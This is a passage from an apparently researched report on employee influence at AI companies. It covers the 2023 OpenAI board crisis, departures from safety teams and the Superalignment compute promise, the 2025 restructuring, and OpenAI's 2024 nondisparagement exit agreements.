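Some were clearly loyal to Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned two days before Microsoft announced its offer, and most of the staff had declared their support by Saturday night. But not everyone who wanted Altman back trusted him. Murati testified that he told people contradictory things and was "creating chaos", yet she wanted him to stay because she feared the company would blow up (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends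 himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

The board's silence made many people angry. SemiAnalysis wrote during the crisis that the directors had not explained themselves even inside the company. Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* that the signatories complained the board had given them no written evidence, and said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They also objected that when executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, the board replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later attributed the remark to Toner. A nonprofit's director could defend that view, since her duty was to the mission and not to the business, but it was a disastrous thing for employees to hear from a board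 that would not tell them what Altman had done.

Many of them also stood to lose a lot of money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees rarely had a chance to sell them. The sale was due to end in early December, but nobody had yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. One employee told *Business Insider* that Altman was "not the best CEO, but millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake.

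OpenAI's lawyers disputed this explanation in May 2025, telling California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted solely for money. A former employee who had signed called this a lie and said that colleagues had repeatedly discussed what the crisis meant for the share sale. The former employee also said that many of them had not really trusted Altman but thought the company would die if they didn't sign. The lawyers may be right that money was not the only motive, since Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

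Some employees told *Business Insider* that they had felt pressure to sign. In 2024 Toner said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Refusing became riskier as the list grew, because if Altman returned he could easily identify the 23 who had not signed. The first few hundred people can't have signed for fear of standing out, but some of them may have felt pressure from executives who had already signed.

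The most likely explanation for the large majority is that employees feared the company would collapse and their shares would become worthless. These two fears are almost impossible to separate, and the board's silence made both worse because employees could not judge whether removing Altman was worth the risk. A smaller core probably acted out of loyalty and would have left for Microsoft whatever happened to the shares. Pressure from colleagues and managers helps explain why support reached 97% at a company whose staff had been divided over safety and commercial growth.

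### The decision that staff overturned

The board existed to restrain OpenAI when commercial interests conflicted with its mission, and its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. In the most effective use of staff power at an AI company so far, the employees' threat to leave reversed his dismissal and removed three of the four directors who had made that decision.

OpenAI's founders had tried to protect the board from investors by limiting investors' returns and denying them control. But OpenAI paid its employees partly in shares, so they had much the same interest as investors in keeping the business intact. Although the directors could ignore an investor's complaint, they could not make anyone work for Altman's successor.

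Later testimony suggests that the board had serious grounds for acting. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. If the accusations are true, the board had a serious problem, because it had to rely on executives for much of its information.

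Most of the staff knew little of this when they signed, but Murati knew a good deal, because most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realising that she was the wind.

In March 2024 the law firm that investigated the dismissal found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. *The New Yorker* reported two years later that the investigators had produced no written report. Investors reportedly became warier of nonprofit control after the crisis. In 2024 OpenAI began planning a restructuring that would have ended that control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after public opposition. Directors can still dismiss a chief executive, but they now have to consider whether staff would accept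 the decision.

OpenAI's employees may not be able to use the same power to restrain the company. In 2023, Altman and the investors supported them, and their demand helped protect the value of their own shares. A demand to delay a profitable model would probably meet opposition from Altman and the investors and reduce the value of the employees' shares. No comparable group threatened to leave when safety researchers resigned in 2024.

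### Whether staff corrected a mistake

Many of the signatories would say they saved OpenAI from a badly run board. Sutskever's October 2025 testimony supports part of this. He said the process had been "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced. He had relied on Murati's accounts of several incidents without checking them with the other people involved, and he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. The directors also chose an interim chief executive who began working against their decision almost immediately. Nadella testified that their public explanation "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so closely tied to Microsoft.

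The likely alternative might also have been worse for the mission. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building advanced AI at an ordinary company without a nonprofit board overseeing it. Murati told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she had not acted to bring Altman back. On this view, employees stopped a few powerful people, who had not properly checked their evidence, from doing great damage.

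This is a strong criticism of how the board acted. Sutskever said he kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. That concern justifies secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't justify withholding examples from staff in the days that followed.

It is a weaker argument for reinstating Altman. The employees did not know whether the accusations were true, and they could have demanded the evidence or an independent investigation before anyone made a final decision. Shear had said he intended to hold such an investigation. Instead, they insisted that Altman return first, and the investigation took place while he was running the company again.

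The claim that OpenAI would have collapsed is also partly circular, because by Monday the main danger to the company was that its staff would leave as they had threatened. No single employee could have removed that danger by refusing to sign, so each may have had good reason to sign even if they would all have done better to wait for the evidence.

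## Resignations from safety teams and what they changed

Almost three years before OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a smaller group left and set up a competitor. Safety researchers have kept resigning from AI companies since then, mostly one or two at a time and without publicly threatening to leave first.

### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy. They left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including leading developers of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Fortune (2025) reported that both later criticised OpenAI and Sam Altman and that, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, they described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting". They did not publicly demand changes at OpenAI. Dario Amodei has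 since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

OpenAI did not visibly change course, and writers disagree about how the new company affected the rest of the industry. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that research on the dangers of advanced AI requires access to the most advanced models, so people who worry about those dangers need to build some. Its leaders also hoped that competitors would copy its precautions, and there is some evidence that they did. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous abilities in its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months. But each company can rewrite its policy, as Google did with its AI Principles.

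Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research programmes, argued in a 2025 essay that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI development, first by building larger models at OpenAI and then by competing with it. The best evidence for this is a 2023 report in *The Atlantic* by Hao and Charlie Warzel that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in November 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude that spring but was keeping it for research, so if the report is right, the company sped up ChatGPT's release without releasing its own chatbot.

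This is stronger evidence than the copied policies because it concerns an actual release. However, Google was also developing chatbots, so a race might have started a little later even without Anthropic.

The 2020 and 2021 departures also made later dissent easier. Safety researchers at OpenAI now had another employer that wanted to hire them. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff could ask their companies to hold the same red lines Anthropic was already defending against the Pentagon. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit research centre. Its testing team became METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026.

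### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

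*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received close to that amount. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that the team got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023. On the most generous reading, the researchers would have 20,000 of them in each of the four years. If 20% was the total for the whole period, they might get 5,000 a year, or 1,000 to 2,000 a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If most of the chips came in the fourth year, OpenAI could refuse most requests in 2024 and still claim to be keeping its word. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured,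 so if the company later had a million chips, even 20,000 would be only 2% of them.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer it told US senators that it was keeping the commitment, and that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company. The original wording partly supports OpenAI, since the company had pledged the computing power to a problem and expected "many teams" to contribute. But that problem was how to control superintelligent AI, a much narrower problem than safety in general. The promise is far easier to keep if work on making ChatGPT less abusive counts towards the 20%.

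### The departures of 2024

William Saunders, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. He later said he hadn't wanted to end up working on the *Titanic*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

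Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May and made no public complaint. He had not returned to work since the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Kahn's sources said that without him, the team had nobody with enough standing in the company to win arguments over chips.

Leike resigned the same week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start.

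OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and agreed that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They also said they preferred testing models under development to relying on theories about controlling future ones. Their view of safety research differed from Leike's, and he got little of what he wanted.

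Less than two weeks after Leike's posts, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee to advise its board. Altman was initially a member, but he left in September 2024, when the committee gained the authority to delay a release and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The timing suggests that the resignations contributed to OpenAI's decision to form the committee. But OpenAI was also facing criticism over its exit contracts and over a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's, so it had several reasons to want to look more careful.

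The best available count of the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. A loss of about 14 people, or 47%, is well above ordinary turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its recruits for two years.

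Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. He could not say why everyone had left, but he described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". OpenAI's managers lost safety researchers one or two at a time in 2024, whereas the board in November 2023 had to consider losing nearly everyone at once. The managers also faced no public ultimatum to choose between the group and a particular policy.

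Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither was ready and that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI disbanded his team. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

### Former staff against the restructuring

Some of those who left had their best chance to influence OpenAI the following year. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider the public interest as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable projects, but would no longer control the business.

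On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief against the plan. They included Kokotajlo and Saunders, and most had worked on safety or policy, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the company had used its charter, a published statement of principles, as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff.

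OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". It pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation. Markov was one of those at Anthropic, so he had a competitor's interest in the case. But he also told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge refused to accept the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions before her. Fortune reported that a jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

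The former employees also appealed to the officials who supervise charities. On 23 April 2025, more than 30 people published *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025) counted nine former OpenAI employees among the signatories. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was the first to sign.

The signatories' argument was mainly legal. OpenAI's directors have a duty to pursue its founding mission, which the attorneys general can enforce on the public's behalf. Under the proposed structure, the directors who controlled the technology would have no such duty to the public, and only shareholders could sue them over how they balanced profit against the public benefit. A high price for the nonprofit's stake would not solve the problem, because the nonprofit could no longer buy comparable influence over AGI. The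 signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

OpenAI defended the change by arguing that it needed enormous sums, which investors would provide only in return for ordinary shares. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A nonprofit may also have little influence over AGI if the company it controls is too poor to compete. The signatories answered that OpenAI's mission was to make AGI go well, not to build it first, and that its charter promised to help a safety-conscious competitor that was close to building it.

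On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter appeared, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and give investors ordinary shares without a cap on profits. Jill Horwitz, a law professor, asked in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* who would choose the new company's directors and whether investors would have a say. In August, more than 100 people, including former OpenAI staff, signed another letter asking for more transparency about the plan, according to Encode (2025).

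OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after both attorneys general said they would not object. The former staff and their co-signatories got only part of what they asked for.

| What the April letter's signatories wanted | The position after the restructuring |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns about a quarter of its shares |
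| Investors' profits stay capped | Investors hold ordinary shares with no cap |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | Nearly the same people sit on both boards; by September 2026, two of the foundation's 11 directors sat only on its own |

This counts as a concession, because OpenAI kept the restructuring but changed its terms. Former staff deserve only a small part of the credit. OpenAI attributed its decision to discussions with both attorneys general and with unnamed "civic leaders". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so it had begun about a year before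 the letter. Labour groups, charities and Musk had also opposed the plan. The former employees could describe what OpenAI had told them when they worked there, but the attorneys general had the power to challenge the deal.

The agreements with the states also strengthened what OpenAI had conceded in 2024. The attorneys general made the safety committee's oversight part of their terms, so OpenAI can't abolish it as easily as Google deleted its pledge on weapons. By April 2026, OpenAI had asked the two states to investigate Musk, arguing that his lawsuit could undermine the agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*.

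It is less clear how well the new structure works. In a review published by *The Conversation* and carried in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofits found that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing. A year after the deal, the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The foundation had appointed Christiano as its second independent director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Then, after the Hugging Face break-in, Delaware's justice department served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

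### Three later resignations

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. *Wired* later reported that he had told colleagues his team was torn between rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". People familiar with the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

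Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter attracted much attention, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular bad decision, so the company had nothing specific to reverse.

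Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's decision to test advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that people had confided their medical fears and relationship problems to the chatbot, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She worried that OpenAI would gradually weaken its own rules once it depended on advertising income, as she believed Facebook had done. She did not object to all advertising, and suggested that business customers could subsidise free access or that an independent body could control how the company used people's conversations. OpenAI, which had promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' chats, went ahead with the test.

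| Person | What they objected to | Did they name a decision to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Nothing in public | No |
| Leike | Too little attention and computing power for safety | Yes, how OpenAI divided its resources |
| Saunders | Products coming before safety | No, only a general direction |
| Kokotajlo | Leaders he no longer trusted with AGI | No, only a general direction |
| Brundage | Limits on what he could publish | Partly |
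| Cunningham | Research turning into advocacy | Partly |
| Sharma | The difficulty of acting on one's values | No |
| Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes, with alternatives |

When departing employees name the decision they object to, others can judge whether their resignation changed it. Hitzig and Leike both did this, but neither got what they wanted. Both had already left when they made their case to the public, so neither could offer to stay if the company agreed.

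### Whether to quit or stay

Leike left OpenAI after deciding that he could no longer do his work there, but he told the people who remained that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed. "I am counting on you," he wrote, in posts that Goldman (2024) quoted.

Safety researchers who stay can study models before the public sees them and argue about a release while it can still be delayed. How much the company loses when they leave depends on who replaces them. Suppose a researcher finds ten serious faults a year. If she resigns and the company takes six months to hire someone who finds six a year, it finds three in the first year instead of ten, and six a year after that. If it never fills the job, it loses all ten every year. Her departure makes AI safer only if her work outside the company does more for safety than the company loses.

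The evidence on replacements is mixed. Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities and left for Anthropic three months later. Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety systems work, left in November 2024. But OpenAI could still attract committed people. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were working elsewhere when they published their 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning, then joined OpenAI and kept pressing it on safety until it dismissed them in 2026. Hundreds of their colleagues signed the petition to slow AI development, so the earlier departures had not removed everyone willing to object.

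The case for leaving is strongest when a company won't let people do the work it hired them for. A safety team that cannot get chips may mostly reassure customers and recruits. Markov made a similar complaint about the charter. Safety research also helps companies sell their products. Goldman noted in 2024 that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the best methods for controlling today's language models, so those who stay may be helping the company move faster.

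Kokotajlo added that employees' judgement suffers because their colleagues and financial incentives shape what they consider reasonable. He said it was therefore unsurprising that companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race. He regretted not leaving earlier. But the same reasoning is also a reason to stay, because every sceptic who leaves makes the majority view inside the company harder to challenge.

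Leaving makes it easier for employees to speak out, if their contracts allow it, but speaking out may not change the outcome. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Resignations may also make it harder for a company to recruit. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Some of them probably cared about safety, but Anthropic was also smaller and growing fast, which made its shares attractive. OpenAI told a court that its structure made hiring and retention difficult because competitors could offer ordinary shares. The restructuring let OpenAI offer ordinary shares too.

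The AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun consider the threat to humanity from AI exaggerated. If they are right, OpenAI may have lost little when these researchers left and it moved people from trying to control an imagined superintelligence to working on the faults of existing products.

For those who do take the threat seriously, whether to leave depends mainly on what they control. Someone who can delay a release or win computing power for a team usually gives up more by leaving than a researcher whose requests managers already refuse. That researcher has a better reason to leave if a regulator or a court can use what they know, as the attorneys general could in 2025. Christiano left OpenAI and later became a director of its foundation, where he can vote on who runs the company, which he could not do as an employee.

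## OpenAI's exit agreements and the dispute over nondisparagement

Former employees of an AI company can warn outsiders about what they saw there only if their contracts allow it. Until May 2024, OpenAI made employees who resigned either promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned.

The promise was a nondisparagement agreement, which restricts more than a nondisclosure agreement does. An engineer who has agreed to keep company secrets can't publish the design of a model, but she can still write that the managers are reckless. If she has also signed a nondisparagement agreement, she can't write that either, even if she relies only on public facts.

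### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of share in a holding company. Under the 2023 rules, an employee normally earned, or "vested", a quarter of a grant after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. People who resign from a start-up usually keep their vested shares and lose the rest. But under the governing agreement of the holding company, Aestas, LLC (2023), employees who left also lost their vested units unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days.

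A new employee who read that clause had little reason to worry, because a release of claims is usually just a promise not to sue over past events. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers went much further:

- The leaver kept their vested units in return for signing, and received nothing else.
- They gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims of retaliation, and agreed to settle disputes over the contract in private arbitration.
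- They promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date, and it also covered the company's officers and shareholders.
- They promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but were liable if any of those people told anyone else.
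- If OpenAI proved that they had broken the agreement, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

The word "derogatory" was important because it can describe a true statement, whereas the law already punishes defamation. Departing employees could still give information to government agencies and take part in joint action protected by US labour law.

Most departing employees signed the release. OpenAI's covering letter gave them 60 days to do so, but the release itself became void after seven days if unsigned. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days, according to emails that Vox obtained. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". The representative added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

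One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which holders of a private company's shares can sell them. That would have left him with units worth a great deal on paper but no practical way to sell them.

Aestas let OpenAI decide who could take part in each sale. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time, at what the agreement called fair market value. It could cancel someone's units entirely if it decided in good faith that keeping them as a member would seriously harm the company's interests. A former employee who had signed everything therefore still had reason to avoid annoying OpenAI.

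### Kokotajlo's choice

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He explained the decision on the forum LessWrong, where a user called simeon_c had suggested that donors compensate him. Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he had given up was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least".

Kokotajlo clarified to another reader that the shares made up 85% of his family's total wealth, counting the shares themselves. If the family would have had $1 million with the shares, it had $150,000 without them, so he believed he was giving up nearly six times the value of everything else they owned.

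In return, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, though he wrote that he did not yet know what he wanted to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Someone else asked the forum whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by giving the money away. One reader answered that it was, because nobody who had signed a promise not to criticise a leading AI company should hold a senior post in AI safety or policy. Another thought ordinary confidentiality agreements were reasonable but agreed that secret promises not to criticise were much worse.

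Kokotajlo's choice shows why so few people refused to sign. The public would benefit from anything useful that a former employee revealed, but only the employee's family would lose money. Someone with no scandal to expose would give up a large sum for the right to make comments that might have no effect.

### How the terms became public

On 17 May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in Vox. Her article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper 2024), reported that former employees broke the agreement merely by admitting it existed. The published text keeps the agreement's "terms" confidential, so a lawyer might dispute that reading, but a former employee who tested it would have risked all their shares.

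OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson said the statement "reflects reality".

Sam Altman posted an apology the next day. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said that OpenAI had been correcting the papers for about a month, and invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

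OpenAI had never needed to cancel anyone's units, probably because most departing employees had signed the exit agreements and, as far as outsiders could tell, kept quiet.

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to judge. On 22 May Vox published the Aestas agreement with his signature on it, dated April 2023. The signature does not prove that he knew about the 60-day clause, because chief executives sign many long documents they haven't read closely. But the clause let the company take back its employees' main form of pay, so a lawyer would have had good reason to point it out. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet Kwon had signed an exit letter that plainly stated the condition.

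The new warning about tender offers is stronger evidence than the clause itself that somebody at OpenAI understood what the company was doing. Someone had to write the warning after the former employee challenged the first threat, whereas a clause can stay in a contract for years because nobody rereads it. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees who tried to intervene in Elon Musk's lawsuit, later accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known (Fortune, 2025). The judge did not accept the group's brief, so no court has tested the accusation.

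### A reversal in five days

On the day of the second article, OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees who had already agreed to them. The release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI contacted former staff individually, and several confirmed this publicly. Kokotajlo could keep the shares he thought he had lost.

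OpenAI clearly reversed its policy. It dropped a specific term, said so in writing and applied the change to old agreements as well as new ones.

The episode also does fairly well on the counterfactual test, because OpenAI's offer to former staff grew with each round of publicity. On the Friday it promised only not to cancel their equity, on the Saturday Altman offered to help people who contacted him, and by the following Wednesday the company was releasing nearly all of them from their nondisparagement obligations. People leaving later might have received better terms anyway, if OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for a month. The pressure came from former employees' disclosures. They gave Piper the documents, some presumably breaking the agreement to do so, and Kokotajlo could confirm under his own name that he had expected to lose his equity.

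OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing. It lost no customers and delayed no products, and it gave up nothing by promising never to cancel equity if it had never planned to cancel any. It did lose some control over what former staff could say about it, but the most damaging story they could tell then was about the exit agreements.

Defending the terms would have hurt OpenAI with both its staff and its recruits. Almost every employee expects to leave eventually, so the threat to equity affected people who had no interest in AI safety or in Kokotajlo's views. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Equity often makes up most of the pay at such companies, and recruits would have valued OpenAI's shares less if they thought it could take them back. That would have made it harder for OpenAI to compete for scarce researchers. The Maven protesters had only warned that this could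 happen to Google.

The agreement might also have failed in court. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". To enforce the agreement, OpenAI would have had to pursue a former employee for criticising the company when reporters already had copies of the documents.

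The company did not give up all of its power over leavers, however.

| Term | Position after the announcement of 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units if a leaver would not sign | OpenAI promised never to do it |
| Ban on criticism | Removed from standard papers; former staff released unless the promise was mutual |
| Excluding former staff from share sales | No firm promise |
| Confidentiality agreement signed on joining | Still in force |

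When Vox asked about share sales, OpenAI said that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. That reassured people who had joined a competitor, but not those who had refused to sign the exit agreement or had criticised the company. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had been setting lower sale limits for some former employees but would now treat current and former staff alike.

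The confidentiality agreements still limited what people could reveal. When current and former staff published an open letter about AI risks that June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that these agreements might explain why the accusations were so thin.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The reversal left open whether the old terms had been legal. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Its rules bar companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair asking for swift action. The press obtained the letter through Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

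Whistleblower Network News reported that the letter listed at least four violations. According to the whistleblowers, OpenAI's agreements did not exempt reports to the SEC from the ban on disparagement, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, kept the unlawful terms secret, and made employees waive whistleblower rewards.

The published release gives little support to the first two accusations, because it expressly allowed departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But the complaint also covered other agreements, which may have been stricter. The release fits the accusation about rewards better, because departing employees waived any right to further money from OpenAI for taking part in an official investigation. The SEC pays rewards itself from the penalties it collects, so lawyers could argue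 over whether the waiver covered them. But a former employee reading the waiver without a lawyer might well have concluded that they could not claim a reward.

OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures, and pointed to the changes it had made in May. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

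The same month, five senators asked Altman about the agreements, including whether OpenAI would refuse to enforce permanent bans on criticism. Grassley wrote separately, citing the complaint and a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. On 1 August Altman replied publicly that OpenAI had voided both the bans and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. OpenAI had already announced the same terms in May.

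### Anthropic and the position since 2024

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked people to sign secret nondisparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days that the company had never tied nondisparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had started removing them at the beginning of June, that people who had signed could say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising concerns about safety.

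A departing employee who refused Anthropic's severance agreement would lose extra money that the company had no duty to pay, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take pay that people had already earned. But people who signed Anthropic's agreements made a similar promise not to disparage the company, and some of the agreements did not make clear that they could reveal this promise. Anthropic also conceded less than OpenAI to people who had already signed, because they might not know whether criticism of, say, a military contract or a chief executive's honesty counted as a safety concern. That October, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that no nondisparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

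No one seems to have published a count of how many AI companies still used such clauses in 2025 and 2026. Secret agreements are hard to count from outside, and a former employee who stays silent may just have nothing to say. The evidence on OpenAI is somewhat better. The twelve former employees criticised it in a court filing in 2025, and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 criticised it within days, which suggests that the company has kept its promise.

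Employees who own shares also have a reason to stay quiet without any contract, because criticism might reduce their value. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up only unvested shares.

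Andrew Ho spoke against his own financial interest. He left OpenAI in July 2026 to start a company selling training data to AI laboratories, and the next morning he advised his former colleagues to sell their shares when they could, saying the leading laboratories were overvalued. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, a large part of his wealth, which he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing and a further waiting period.

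## The right-to-warn letter and legal protection for people who speak up

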